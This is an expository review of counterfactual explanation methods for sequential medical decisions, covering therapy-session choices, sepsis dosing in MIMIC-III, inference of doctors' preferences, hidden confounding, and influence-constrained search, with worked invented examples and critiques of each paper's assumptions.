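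A small invented case shows the arithmetic. A patient starts out sick, and each of three steps earns 1 if the patient is well at that step. The recorded actions were A, A, A, and the patient stayed sick throughout. Suppose that, given this record, B at the first step would have cured the patient with probability 0.4. B at the second step would have cured a patient who was still sick with probability 0.9. A well patient stays well under either action. A cure only shows in the reward from the next step on, so changing the third action gains nothing. (In the paper's model, two steps with the same recorded state, action and result have the same updated chances. To let B work better later, one has to treat "sick at the first step" and "sick at the second step" as separate states.)

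| Steps left | Patient | No changes left | One change left | Two changes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sick | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Well | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Sick | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Well | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Sick | 0 | 0.9 | 1.34 |

The answers are in the bottom row. With a budget of one change, changing the first action gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, because a patient cured at the first step is well for two steps. Changing the second action instead gives 0.9, so it is the better choice. With a budget of two, the patient gets B at the first step and, if that fails, B again at the second, which gives 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.34.

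### Why the answer is a policy

With two changes allowed, the second depends on the result of the first. In 40 percent of replays, B works at once and the explanation is B, A, A. In the other 60 percent, the patient is still sick and the explanation is B, B, A. Always using B, B, A would earn the same 1.34 here, because B does not harm a well patient. If B made half of all well patients sick again, that fixed sequence would earn 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.14, while the policy that adapts to the first result would still earn 1.34.

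One episode can therefore have several explanations. To produce one, Tsirtsis and colleagues run the policy in the counterfactual MDP, draw each next state at random, and note which actions differ from the recorded ones. Repeating this many times gives a set of explanations, along with how often each one occurs and its average outcome.

The paper describes the policy as providing the best explanation for every way that chance could have gone, but its proof establishes only that the policy is best on average. In the example with a budget of one, the policy changes the second action and earns at most 1. There was a 40 percent chance that B would have worked at the first step, and in those cases changing the first action instead would have earned 2. The best average is still a sensible target, because nobody can tell from the record whether B would have worked at the first step for this patient.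 But a therapist who is told that a particular session should have gone differently should take that as a statement about averages.

When keeping the recorded action and switching to another are tied, the method keeps the recorded one, so the explanation leaves out changes that gain nothing. It still includes changes that gain almost nothing, because the method doesn't penalize using up the budget. The updated probabilities come from random samples, so some of these tiny gains will be sampling error. An analyst can guard against this by checking how much each extra change adds and stopping when it adds little. This is easy because one run of the algorithm also produces the best value for every smaller budget.

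The running time is O(*n*²*mTk*), for *n* states, *m* actions, *T* steps and a budget of *k*. The table has about *nTk* entries, and each entry requires trying *m* actions and summing over *n* next states. The therapy data has 5 states and 11 actions, so 20 sessions with a budget of three require about 16,500 small calculations. Checking every fixed sequence with up to three changes would mean going through 1,159,201 sequences. Estimating the updated chances takes longer than the search, with an average of 62 seconds per episode in the simulations.

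The method's weak point is the number of states, *n*. Five measurements with five levels each give 3,125 states, which makes *n*² nearly ten million. Estimating the transition probabilities also takes more data as the number of states grows, so anyone using the method has a strong reason to describe patients coarsely.

### More chance, more explanations

Tsirtsis and colleagues first tested the method on random decision processes with 20 states, 10 actions and 20 steps. The states were numbered 0 to 19, and the reward at each step was the state's number. Each action in each state had one favored next state, and a parameter α controlled how much probability went to the others. At α = 0 the favored state always followed, and at α = 1 it followed only about one time in ten. They ran 500 episodes, in which the simulated decision maker took the optimal action 95 percent of the time and otherwise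 picked another action at random.

The average outcome of the replays was better than the recorded outcome in every case. This was nearly guaranteed, because the policy can always repeat the recorded actions. Larger budgets *k* brought larger gains. As α rose, the average outcome fell but the percentage gain over the record grew, up to around 10 percent. When α was high, the number of distinct explanations per episode rose quickly with *k*, so the paper recommends small budgets.

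The paper suggests that explanations may be more valuable to a learner when outcomes are more uncertain. The simulations give reason to doubt this, because the decision maker made only about one mistake per episode, and a mistake matters less when the next state depends mostly on chance. A gain that grows with uncertainty probably reflects knowing in hindsight how chance played out more than lessons the learner could use next time. The paper notes that even an optimal policy's actions can look suboptimal in retrospect.

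### Seventy-three patients

The therapy records come from a trial reported in *Efficacy of hypnotherapy compared to cognitive behavioral therapy* (2021). The trial randomly assigned 152 patients with mild to moderate depression to one of the two treatments, for 16 to 20 sessions over six months, and found that hypnotherapy was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Tsirtsis and colleagues took the 77 patients who received cognitive behavioral therapy and dropped four who had attended fewer than 10 sessions, leaving 73 who had attended between 10 and 20.

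At each session the patient filled in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire with nine questions about depressive symptoms, each scored from 0 to 3. The five states are the usual bands for the total score: none (0–4), mild (5–9), moderate (10–14), moderately severe (15–19) and severe (20–27). A session is worth 5 points in the lowest band and 1 point in the highest, and the outcome is the sum of these points over all sessions.

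The actions are the therapists' choices among 11 themes, which group 24 topics from the treatment manual. The two that matter most here are behavioral activation, in which patient and therapist discuss pleasant activities, daily structure and the obstacles to both, and cognitive restructuring, in which they identify the patient's automatic thoughts and check whether they are true. The introductory and closing sessions stayed fixed, so the search could use nine themes.

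To estimate the transition probabilities, Tsirtsis and colleagues counted how often patients in each band moved to each other band after each theme. To these counts they added one imaginary observation each for moving down a band, staying put and moving up a band, and a hundredth of one for any larger jump. They set the reward to minus infinity for any theme that no therapist had used in a given band, so that the method would never recommend it there.

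The gains were small. With three changes allowed, the average outcome improved by at least 3 percent for only 20 percent of the patients, and allowing more changes added little. For a patient with a total of 60 points, 3 percent is 1.8 points, or roughly two sessions spent one band lower. With up to four changes allowed, each patient had on average fewer than ten distinct explanations, few enough to show to a therapist.

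Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that most therapists' choices were almost optimal in retrospect. The gains could also be small because the themes hardly differ in a model this coarse, in which case no sequence could do much better or worse. In one of their comparisons, a policy that used its budget on random themes made outcomes clearly worse as the budget grew, which counts against this second explanation. But this comparison lifted the ban on untried combinations. For those combinations, the imaginary observations give a patient in a middle band equal chances of improving, staying the same and getting worse, which may account for part of the harm.

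The same comparison included a greedy policy, which looks only one step ahead. In the three-step example, it would use its single change on the first action and score 0.8. The optimal policy did better than all the others, by the widest margin when few changes were allowed. All the policies ran in the same counterfactual model, so the result is evidence that the search works, but it doesn't show whether the model describes patients accurately.

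### The patient who got worse again

The main example is a patient with 18 sessions for whom three changes improved the average outcome by 9.5 percent. Tsirtsis and colleagues plot this patient's replayed totals on a scale from about 40 to 50 points, so the gain is about four points, the same as spending four sessions one band lower. Most of the 1,000 replays ended better than the real therapy.

The changes clustered at the 11th, 14th and 17th sessions. The patient had shown signs of recovery earlier but was getting worse again by the 11th session. The explanations consistently replaced some of the cognitive restructuring sessions with behavioral activation, especially at the start of this decline. In the best replay, the patient mostly avoided the decline.

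Tsirtsis and colleagues showed the recommendation to a clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial. She found it sensible, because cognitive restructuring is very hard with patients who have severe symptoms, and therapists commonly use behavioral activation instead.

Her answer supports the advice as a general rule, but it is much weaker evidence that this patient would have improved, which is the counterfactual claim. She was also judging a case picked for its unusually large gain, and the replay in which the decline mostly disappears is the best of 1,000. Still, unlike many explanations, the advice is actionable, because the therapist was free to choose the theme and the severity score that pointed to a different one was available at the session.

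For most of the five other patients studied, every replay was at least as good as the real therapy, though usually only slightly better. For a few, the changes had a small chance of making things worse. The changes again fell in a handful of sessions, usually near the beginning or end of the therapy.

### How much the data can support

The 73 therapies contain at most 1,387 steps from one session to the next. An even spread over the 55 combinations of band and theme would give each about 25 observations, but the real spread is surely uneven. The patient under review is also one of the 73 whose data were used to make the estimates.

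Sparse data matter more here than in an ordinary average, because the search looks for the theme with the best estimate. Suppose therapists used one theme only once with patients in the moderate band, and that patient improved. The estimated chance of improvement is then about 0.50. A theme used 30 times, with ten patients improving, ten staying put and ten getting worse, has an estimate of 0.33. For a patient who got worse after the second theme, the Gumbel-max model would appear to show a one-in-four chance of improvement under the first, based on a single patient's result. If the two themes had equal estimates, the model would predict no change. Errors in the estimates can therefore create a false gain, but a patient's bad luck alone can't. The analysis uses the average estimate for each chance and ignores how uncertain it is.

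The five bands also lose a lot of information. A drop from 15 points to 14 counts as an improvement of a whole band, while a drop from 14 to 10 counts as no change. Tsirtsis and Rodriguez (2023) later said they extended the method because many real measurements are continuous. The state also doesn't record what the therapy has already covered, so a fourth session of behavioral activation counts the same as the first.

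Timing is another problem, because the PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks but the sessions were weekly. About half of the period a patient describes at the next session came before the session whose effect the model is meant to measure. Some of that session's effect will not appear until a week later, when the model attributes it to a different theme.

The data come from a trial that randomized patients between two therapies but let therapists choose the themes. Brockmann, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026) report in *Predictors and Moderators of Post-Treatment Depression Severity* that therapists could order the modules to suit each patient. They also found two factors, neither captured by the five bands, that predicted depression after treatment in both therapies, after adjusting for initial severity. Patients with more confidence in their own abilities ended up less depressed, and those with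 longer episodes ended up more depressed.

This is a problem because the method assumes that nothing outside the recorded state influenced both the choice of theme and the patient's progress. Tsirtsis states this assumption in his doctoral thesis, *Strategic and counterfactual reasoning in AI-assisted decision making* (2025), and leaves relaxing it to future work. If it is wrong, the estimates could be biased in either direction. If therapists saved cognitive restructuring for patients who seemed ready for it, restructuring would look better than it is, and the case for behavioral activation would be stronger than the estimates suggest. If they used behavioral activation mostly in the early weeks, and patients tended to improve fastest then whatever the theme, some of that improvement would be wrongly attributed to behavioral activation. The trial had no untreated group, so its data cannot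 separate the effect of the sessions from recovery that would have happened anyway.

Even if the transition probabilities were known exactly, analysts would still have to choose a causal model. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the Gumbel-max model, and they call for work with alternatives. Lally and colleagues have since developed a method that searches for policies with the best worst-case performance over a range of possible transition probabilities.

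Tsirtsis and colleagues warn that their results depend on their modeling assumptions and do not suggest medical malpractice. The warning about malpractice would still apply if every assumption held, because a replay uses later events that no therapist could have known about when choosing a session's theme.

The therapists whose decisions the method reviewed never saw the explanations. The 2021 paper proposed a study in which they would. In his thesis four years later, Tsirtsis still lists experiments with human experts as a next step and names cognitive behavioral therapy as one possible field.

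## Intensive-care records with continuous measurements

The therapy study sorted patients into a few bands. This is impractical in intensive care, where nine measurements with five levels each would give almost two million states. In *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) instead represent the measurements as real numbers. They keep the change budget *k* but need a different causal model and search method.

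### One recorded step fixes the noise

In the Gumbel-max model, many noise values could have produced the same recorded step, so each replay has to draw one of them at random. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez use a bijective model. For a given state and action, each noise value leads to its own next state, and each next state comes from exactly one noise value. The function *g* that computes the next state can therefore be run backward to find the noise, *u*ₜ = *g*⁻¹(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁). Putting that noise back into *g* with another state *s* and action *a* gives the counterfactual next state:

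*s*′ = *g*(*s*, *a*, *g*⁻¹(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)).

The simplest case is an additive-noise model, in which the next state is an expected value plus the noise. Take an invented patient with an organ-failure score, where higher is worse. A low dose of some drug brings the score to 90 percent of its current value on average, and a high dose brings it to 70 percent. The patient starts at 10, receives the low dose twice, and gets worse, to 11 and then 12. The replay with a high dose at the first step goes as follows:

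1. The model expected 10 × 0.9 = 9 after the first dose. The score was 11, so the noise was +2.
2. It expected 11 × 0.9 = 9.9 after the second dose. The score was 12, so the noise was +2.1.
3. With a high dose first, the score would have been 10 × 0.7 + 2 = 9.
4. With the recorded low dose after that, it would have been 9 × 0.9 + 2.1 = 10.2.

The three scores add up to 29.2 instead of 33. Changing only the second dose would have given 30.8, so if only one change is allowed, the first dose is the better choice. An interventional prediction would have given 7 and 6.3 for the two later scores, because it doesn't account for this patient doing worse than expected both times.

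Since the replay is deterministic, the explanation is a single list of actions, whereas the therapy method had to produce a policy. A list is easier to read, but it relies on more hindsight because the search chooses each dose knowing exactly how chance affected the patient at every later step.

### When the answer is unique

Two bijective models can fit the same data and still give different counterfactuals. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) gives an example with noise *U* distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. In the first model, a treated patient's result is *U* and an untreated patient's is *U* − 1. In the second, the treated result is also *U*, but the untreated result is −*U*. In both models, treated results are uniform between 0 and 1 and untreated results are uniform between −1 and 0. For an untreated patient with a result of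 −0.3, the result with treatment would have been 0.7 under the first model and 0.3 under the second.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that, for a single measurement with a single noise term, the answer is unique if raising the noise term always moves the result in the same direction, whatever the treatment. The patient then keeps the same rank under each treatment, so someone who did better than 80 percent of similar patients under one would also have done so under the other. This condition is the continuous version of monotonicity, and it can fail for similar reasons. For example, a patient with a weak heart might do better than most on a little fluid but worse than most on a lot.

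Models that fit the data equally well can also give different counterfactuals when several measurements share several noise terms. Suppose the noise consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers, one for blood pressure and one for kidney function. Plotted together, they form a round cloud that looks the same after a quarter turn. A model that turns the cloud before applying a high dose, but not before a low dose, therefore fits any data as well as a model that never turns it. If a patient's blood pressure was unexpectedly bad on the low dose, the model with the turn implies that the unexpected result on the high dose would have been in kidney function instead.

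Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez avoid this with an element-wise bijective model, in which each measurement has its own noise term, though the terms may be correlated. They prove that any two such models that fit the same data give the same counterfactual predictions. The proof takes for granted that the noise pushes a measurement in the same direction under every action. The example of treated and untreated patients shows that this is a separate condition. The model in their experiment multiplies the noise by a scale that depends on the state and action, then adds the result to the expected value. It meets the condition as long as the scale stays positive.

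The theorem establishes that models of this kind agree with one another, but real patients may not follow any of them. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose a way to measure how much counterfactual predictions can differ between models that fit the data equally well. They train a second model to fit as well as the first while disagreeing with its counterfactual predictions as much as possible. With a model known to give unique answers, the fit got worse as soon as they pushed for disagreement. With a synthetic model that had two noise terms, the second model could fit well until its disagreement was about as large as the typical effect of changing the input, which is large enough to make the predictions of little use. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) also starts from the premise that a good fit is not enough, and looks for conditions that could replace the same-direction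 rule.

### A harder search

Dynamic programming was fast in the therapy study because many action sequences led to the same few states. With real-valued measurements, almost every sequence leads to a different state, so the algorithm can reuse few results.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. They do so by turning the partition problem, which is known to be hard, into an episode. The partition problem asks whether a set of whole numbers, such as 3, 5 and 8, can be split into two groups with equal sums. The episode has one step for each number, where one action adds the number to a running total and the other leaves it out. The final reward is zero if the total is exactly half the sum of all the numbers, and negative otherwise. Finding the best action sequence therefore shows whether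 an equal split exists.

In the proof, the explanation may change every action. A small fixed limit on the number of changes makes the problem much easier, because the number of possible sequences then grows only polynomially with the length of the episode. With 12 steps, 25 actions and up to three changes, there are 3,079,585 sequences. That is a lot of replays for one patient, but it is possible to run them all.

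To avoid trying every action sequence, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez use A\*, a standard search algorithm that builds sequences one action at a time. It always extends the partial sequence with the highest total of the reward so far and an estimate of the best reward still obtainable. If the estimate is never too low, the first complete sequence that A\* selects is the best one, because even the optimistic totals of the unfinished sequences are no higher.

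The estimate comes from a Lipschitz bound. Under this bound, if two patients receive the same treatment and have the same noise, the distance between their measurements grows by a factor of at most *K* in one step. If the reward also changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the highest total rewards the two patients can still reach differ by at most *L* times the distance between them. *L* is 1 at the last step, and at each earlier step it is 1 plus *K* times the value of *L* at the following step.

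The algorithm first computes optimistic totals for a set of reference states, taken from the recorded episode and 2,000 randomly altered versions of it. It can then use them to bound the total for any other state. For example, if a reference patient can reach at most −30, *L* is 4 and another patient is 2 units away, the other patient can reach at most −22. The algorithm takes the lowest such bound over all the reference states.

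A larger *K* makes these bounds looser. Over 12 steps, *L* at the first step is 12 if *K* is 1, but about 74 if *K* is 1.3. The search then has to follow many more sequences before ruling them out, and in the worst case it tries them all.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez therefore trained their model with a tight limit on how fast differences between patients can grow. This made its log-likelihood, a measure of how well it predicts patients' next measurements, 6 percent lower than that of the best model without a limit. They consider it a mild assumption that differences grow slowly, because similar patients under similar conditions should develop similarly. But their limit allows only slight growth from one step to the next, and septic patients can deteriorate suddenly after a small change, which would be hard to represent in this model.

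### Sixteen thousand sepsis patients

The data came from MIMIC-III, prepared as for the AI Clinician, with one step for every four hours. Of the 20,926 sepsis patients, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez kept the 15,992 with 10 to 20 steps. This left out patients with less than 40 hours of data, including any who died or recovered quickly. The actions were again 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

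Each state had 13 features. Age, gender, readmission and mechanical ventilation kept their recorded values in every replay. The model computed the other nine, which are listed in an appendix to *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*: the SOFA score (a standard score of organ failure), blood pressure, urine output, creatinine, bilirubin, platelet count, the Glasgow Coma Scale, the oxygen level in the blood and the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. The reward at each step was the negative of the SOFA score, so the best alternative has the lowest total SOFA score.

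The speed tests used 200 patients with 12 steps each and budgets from zero to six changes. The plots show an average search time of roughly 10 to 20 seconds for three changes at the usual settings, and the time rises steeply with the budget. A\* did about as much work as an exhaustive search of 7,355 sequences, out of more than 3 million possible ones.

For the whole cohort, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez allowed three changes. The median patient's total SOFA score would have been 5 percent lower. For 176 patients, or 1.1 percent, the predicted improvement was at least 15 percent. In the speed-test group, each additional change brought a smaller gain than the one before.

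They present one patient with a predicted improvement of 19.9 percent. In the replay, the patient received more fluid early on and vasopressors in place of some of the later fluid, and the SOFA score was lower over time. They call the case anecdotal but plausible, because other research has linked early fluids in septic shock to lower mortality. They report no clinician's opinion of it but suggest that the doctors who made the original decisions should evaluate such explanations in future studies.

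Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez conclude from the 5 percent median that most treatment was close to optimal, even in hindsight. Another explanation is the model's limit on growing differences, which keeps the gains small because the benefit of a better early dose can persist but can hardly build on itself.

The large gains are doubtful because a search for the best prediction tends to pick out the model's errors, as in the therapy study, and here it covers millions of sequences. It also lacks that study's ban on untried actions, so it can choose doses that doctors never gave to patients in that condition, for which the model has little data. The 176 patients may include some who were treated poorly and others whose outcomes the model predicted poorly. Their charts are still reasonable ones for an expert to read first, which is how the paper proposes to use them.

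The choice of measurements adds further problems. SOFA is a fixed formula, but the model predicts the score separately, with its own noise, so the replayed score may not match the replayed blood pressure or creatinine. The formula also adds points for vasopressors, so a lower dose can reduce the score without making the patient healthier. Staff largely set the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, but the model treats it as a reaction of the patient's body. Ventilation stays as recorded even when the replayed patient has improved enough that doctors might have stopped it.

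Doses are also continuous, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* treats insulin doses that way. It looks for doses that raise the total reward while keeping the total relative change small, and it can require some of them to follow a doctor's prescription. In its main example, an hour of simulated blood-sugar control scores 12.8 with the recorded doses and 13.7 with the altered ones. The method uses no causal model. It runs each alternative from the first recorded state with new random events, so an improvement may be due to luck rather than the altered doses.

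### Why the doctors chose as they did

A replay can suggest that more fluid would have helped without explaining why the doctor gave less. In *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020) address the doctor's reasons. They assume that doctors choose treatments by weighing the likely results, and they try to infer from those choices how much weight each result was given.

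Their example is a cancer treatment that shrinks a tumor but has side effects. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of two predictions: tumor size and side-effect severity after that action, given the patient's history. Suppose treatment would reduce the tumor by 0.2 and increase the side effects by 0.1, on scales from 0 to 1. A doctor with weights of −0.7 on the tumor and −0.3 on side effects gains 0.14 − 0.03 = 0.11 in reward by treating. With the weights reversed, the gain is 0.06 − 0.07 = −0.01, so the doctor would rather wait.

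The method, called counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning, starts with random weights and finds the best policy for them. It compares the predicted results of this policy with the results of the doctors' recorded choices, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats. The predictions are interventional, although Bica and colleagues call them counterfactual, because they use only what the doctor knew before acting and not how the patient then did. The method therefore has no noise to infer and does not need a bijective or Gumbel-max model.

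Bica and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation with known weights of −0.3 and −0.7. It recovered the weights better than the two alternative methods and matched 81.8 percent of the simulated doctor's actions. They then applied it to 6,631 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III who had received antibiotics. Temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count. The recovered policy matched 83.4 percent of the doctors' decisions, compared with 70.1 to 77.5 percent for the other methods.

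Bica and colleagues point out that fever and a high white cell count are established warning signs of serious infection, so the weights agree with medical practice. This is a useful check, but a less predictable result would have been stronger evidence. Nobody knows the real doctors' weights, and different weights can lead to the same decisions. The weights also don't show why a doctor responds to fever. A doctor may prescribe antibiotics because fever suggests an infection, without caring much about the temperature itself, and the method would still describe this as a preference for a lower temperature.

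Bica and colleagues describe how doctors behave in effect, and don't claim that doctors actually calculate this way. Their description could help a hospital notice that its doctors treat more aggressively than those elsewhere. Such an explanation can be faithful to the doctors' policy without showing whether the policy is good.

### What the doctor saw and the record leaves out

Like the therapy study, both methods assume that there are no hidden confounders, which are factors missing from the record that influenced both the treatment and the patient's progress. A doctor at the bedside sees many possible ones, such as a patient's color, breathing or confusion. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) notes that previously collected data cannot confirm this assumption and that it is often false in practice.

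An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. All the patients have the same recorded score of 10, but half of them look gray, which nobody writes down. The high dose lowers the next score by one point for everyone. Doctors give it mostly to the patients who look gray:

| Patients | Next score, low dose | Next score, high dose | Share given the high dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look gray | 12 | 11 | 90% |
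| Do not look gray | 9 | 8 | 10% |
| Average in the records | 9.3 | 10.7 | 50% |

In the records, the high dose appears to raise the score by 1.4 points. If a gray patient received the high dose and scored 11, an additive-noise model fitted to these records would compare that score with its prediction of 10.7 and infer noise of +0.3. It would then predict that the low dose would have led to a score of 9.6, when the true score would have been 12. The explanation would lead the doctor to believe that the high dose was a mistake when it was the better choice. More records of the same kind would only reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting the error.

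The method of Bica and colleagues would instead go wrong in explaining the doctors' choices. It would predict that the high dose makes patients worse, yet the data would correctly show doctors choosing it half the time. The recovered weights would therefore suggest that these doctors cared little about the score, when they were in fact giving the stronger treatment to the patients who looked sickest.

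Unlike the hidden glucose in the sepsis simulator, a patient's color may not be in the chart for an auditor to find.

### Working around a hidden cause

The simplest remedy is to use more of the data the hospital recorded. The 13 features in the sepsis experiment leave out lactate and temperature, although MIMIC-III contains both and doctors pay attention to them. When a variable was not recorded, related signals can partly stand in for it. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulated physicians whose doses depended on a patient's hidden sensitivity to the drug. A policy that adjusted for recorded signals related to that sensitivity did better than one that made no adjustment, and its advantage grew as the physicians' choices became more biased. The adjustment helps only to the extent that the recorded signals reflect the hidden cause.

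Another remedy uses an instrumental variable, which affects the treatment but has no other connection with the patient's progress. The duty roster might qualify if some doctors give more fluid than others and patients' arrival doesn't depend on who is working. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) proves that an instrument can make the counterfactual answer unique for a single measurement despite hidden confounding. The measurement must still move in only one direction as the noise increases, and the instrument must influence the treatment strongly and have at least as many values as the treatment. For 25 dose combinations, that means at least 25 doctors with clearly different habits. *Flow IV* (2025) extends the approach to several measurements at once, under an assumption about the order in which the noise terms enter them.

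The doctor's intention can also serve as evidence. Bareinboim and colleagues describe policies that take into account which action the decision maker was about to choose. In the invented example, a doctor who intends to give the high dose is probably looking at a gray patient, so the intention reveals most of what the record leaves out. Old records are not enough to learn such a policy, because they contain only cases in which doctors did what they intended. Learning it would also require observing what happens when doctors do something else.

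If none of this is available, researchers can run a sensitivity analysis, in which they set a limit on a hidden cause's influence and compute the range of results that remain possible. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a narrow range means the estimate is trustworthy despite the confounding, while a wide range means researchers need more data about the hidden cause.

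Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez left counterfactual search under confounding to future work. Lally, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models*, have since combined such a search with sensitivity analysis, though for discrete states. They assume a hidden trait that is fixed within an episode and changes the odds of any next state by at most a factor of Δ. They then search for the policy with the best worst-case outcome. To choose Δ, they hide each recorded variable in turn, measure how much the odds shift, and take the largest shift. This assumes that the hidden trait matters no more than the most influential recorded variable.

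They tested the method in Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, this time with glucose visible and only diabetes hidden. Rewards ran from −10 for death to 10 for discharge. For ten diabetic patients, the calculated worst case was an average gain of 3.4 over the recorded treatment, and the actual gain in the full simulator was 7.4. For ten patients without diabetes, the worst case was an average loss of 0.5, and the actual result was a gain of 5.0. The policies therefore did better on average than the worst case, but the size of the gain is very uncertain because there were so few patients and a spread of 7 to 11 points around each average.

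The method allows for a hidden trait that changes how patients respond, but not for doctors who notice the trait and choose the treatment accordingly. It averages the predictions for diabetic and other patients by their shares of the whole population, and requires the average to match the recorded results of each treatment. This is correct only if the same share of patients has the hidden trait under every treatment. In the invented example, 90 percent of the patients who received the high dose looked gray, compared with 10 percent of those who received the low dose.

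## An epidemic model: when the alternative history loses its link to the real one

A replay can drift so far from the recorded episode that the record no longer affects it. If the replayed patient is in a very different condition by week three, the real patient's third week may not help predict how the replayed patient would respond. The replay still produces an answer, but it describes a typical patient in that condition. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, define this problem for the Gumbel-max model and propose a search that avoids it. They tested it on a small epidemic model, a grid world and the sepsis simulator.

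### What one recorded step can reveal

Suppose a patient receives insulin and her blood sugar unexpectedly rises. In the Gumbel-max model, this observation makes a rise more likely in the replay, as long as the alternative treatment could also have led to one. It does not change the chances of results that the recorded treatment could never have produced.

The race from the sepsis case, in which the first state to arrive becomes the next state, explains why. We know from the record that the winner arrived before every other state that could have followed. We know nothing about the arrival times of states that could not have followed, because they were not in the race. If the alternative state and action lead only to such states, the replay has to draw every arrival time afresh. The counterfactual probabilities then equal the MDP's ordinary transition probabilities, and the prediction is interventional.

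Kazemi and colleagues turn this into a test. The record has one-step influence on a state and action in the replay if that pair shares at least one possible next state with the state and action recorded at the same step. The test needs only the MDP's transition probabilities, so it doesn't require sampling noise.

Requiring one-step influence throughout is often too strict, because it can leave the recorded episode as the only one allowed. The relaxed version has an influence horizon, *h*. From each point in the replay, there must be some route that comes under one-step influence within *h* steps. Near the end of the episode, too few steps remain to check this, and Kazemi and colleagues assume that the condition holds. (They write *k* for the horizon and *m* for the change budget.)

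Their algorithm removes everything that breaks the condition before the search begins:

1. List every state that could have followed one of the recorded state-action pairs.
2. Search backward through the MDP for up to *h* steps, adding every state from which one of the listed states can be reached.
3. Keep only the transitions between these states, but restore all transitions in the last *h* − 1 steps.
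4. Delete unreachable states, states with no way out, and any action with some chance of leading outside what remains.

The dynamic programming method from the therapy study then finds the best policy with at most *k* changes in the reduced counterfactual MDP. A smaller *h* keeps the alternative closer to the record, but even a small *h* guarantees this only loosely, because step 2 accepts any route back to the listed states, including one that the chosen policy would never take.

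### Ten people and twenty vaccines

In the epidemic model, a state consists of the numbers of susceptible people, infected people and vaccines left. At each step, a health authority can vaccinate one infected person, vaccinate one susceptible person or do nothing. Vaccination uses one vaccine and permanently removes the person from the outbreak. The reward is minus the number of infected people, and they infect a random number of others. With one infected person among ten, the model's formula gives a 0.9 probability that a second person is infected by the next step.

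The recorded episode starts with 9 susceptible people, 1 infected person and 20 vaccines. The authority does nothing for seven steps. Almost any change would be an improvement, which makes it easier to see the drawbacks of the horizon.

For horizons above 2, the average outcome improved whenever *h* or the number of allowed changes increased. With four changes allowed, infections fell when *h* rose from 6 to 7. With one change, they fell sharply between *h* = 3 and *h* = 8. A horizon of 8 is longer than the episode and imposes no constraint. The answer is then to vaccinate the one infected person at the first step, which ends the outbreak because nobody is left to spread the disease.

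At *h* = 7, the first action has to stay as it was. Two people are then usually infected at the second step. Vaccinating one of them leaves the other, who infects someone new with probability 8/9, so the authority can contain the outbreak but will probably not end it quickly.

Kazemi and colleagues describe this as an unavoidable trade-off between improving the outcome and keeping the explanation tied to the episode. In the epidemic, though, the explanation lacks that tie at every horizon. The authority in the record never used a vaccine, so every state it could have reached has 20 vaccines left. Any vaccination leads to a state with 19 or fewer, and the number never goes back up. So from the first vaccination on, the replay shares no possible next state with the record, and all its probabilities are the ordinary ones.

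Vaccination is possible in the reduced MDP only because the algorithm restores all transitions in the last *h* − 1 steps. With *h* = 3, the authority can start vaccinating at the sixth step, and with *h* = 7 at the second. The results thus measure the benefit of vaccinating earlier, and do not support Kazemi and colleagues' interpretation that a replay can improve on this episode while remaining informed by it.

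### How much the pruning removes

A smaller counterfactual MDP is also faster to search. Kazemi and colleagues count its states separately for each step of the episode:

| Model | *h* = 1 | *h* = 3 | *h* = 6 | *h* = 7 | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic (7 steps) | 8 | 43 | 157 | 210 | 19,355 |
| Grid (11 steps) | 12 | 15 | 15 | 147 | 192 |
| Sepsis, catastrophic episode (10 steps) | 11 | 14 | 3,477 | 4,055 | 6,996 |

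Most of the drop from 19,355 to 43 in the epidemic is not due to the influence constraint. Each vaccination removes exactly one vaccine and one person, so the counts of vaccines and people always fall together, and most of the 19,355 combinations of state and step can never occur. Only about 300 are reachable from the starting state in seven steps. If a program left out the rest, the influence constraint at *h* = 3 would reduce the number of combinations sevenfold rather than 450-fold.

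### Disasters are the hardest episodes to stay close to

In the grid world, an agent must cross a 4 × 4 grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, and it sometimes moves in a direction it did not choose. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and entering a dangerous cell in the middle gives −100. Either one ends the episode. In the recorded episode, the agent entered the dangerous cell at step 3.

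Horizons up to 6 allowed no improvement. At *h* = 7, the agent could reach the goal and earn the highest possible value. Kazemi and colleagues present this as a success because the best policy is available without dropping the constraint altogether. But the goal was never a possible next state in the recorded episode, and an agent that reaches it stays there, so only the exemption for the last steps can allow the move into it. With 11 steps and a horizon of 7, the exemption begins at the sixth move, which is also the earliest move that can reach the goal.

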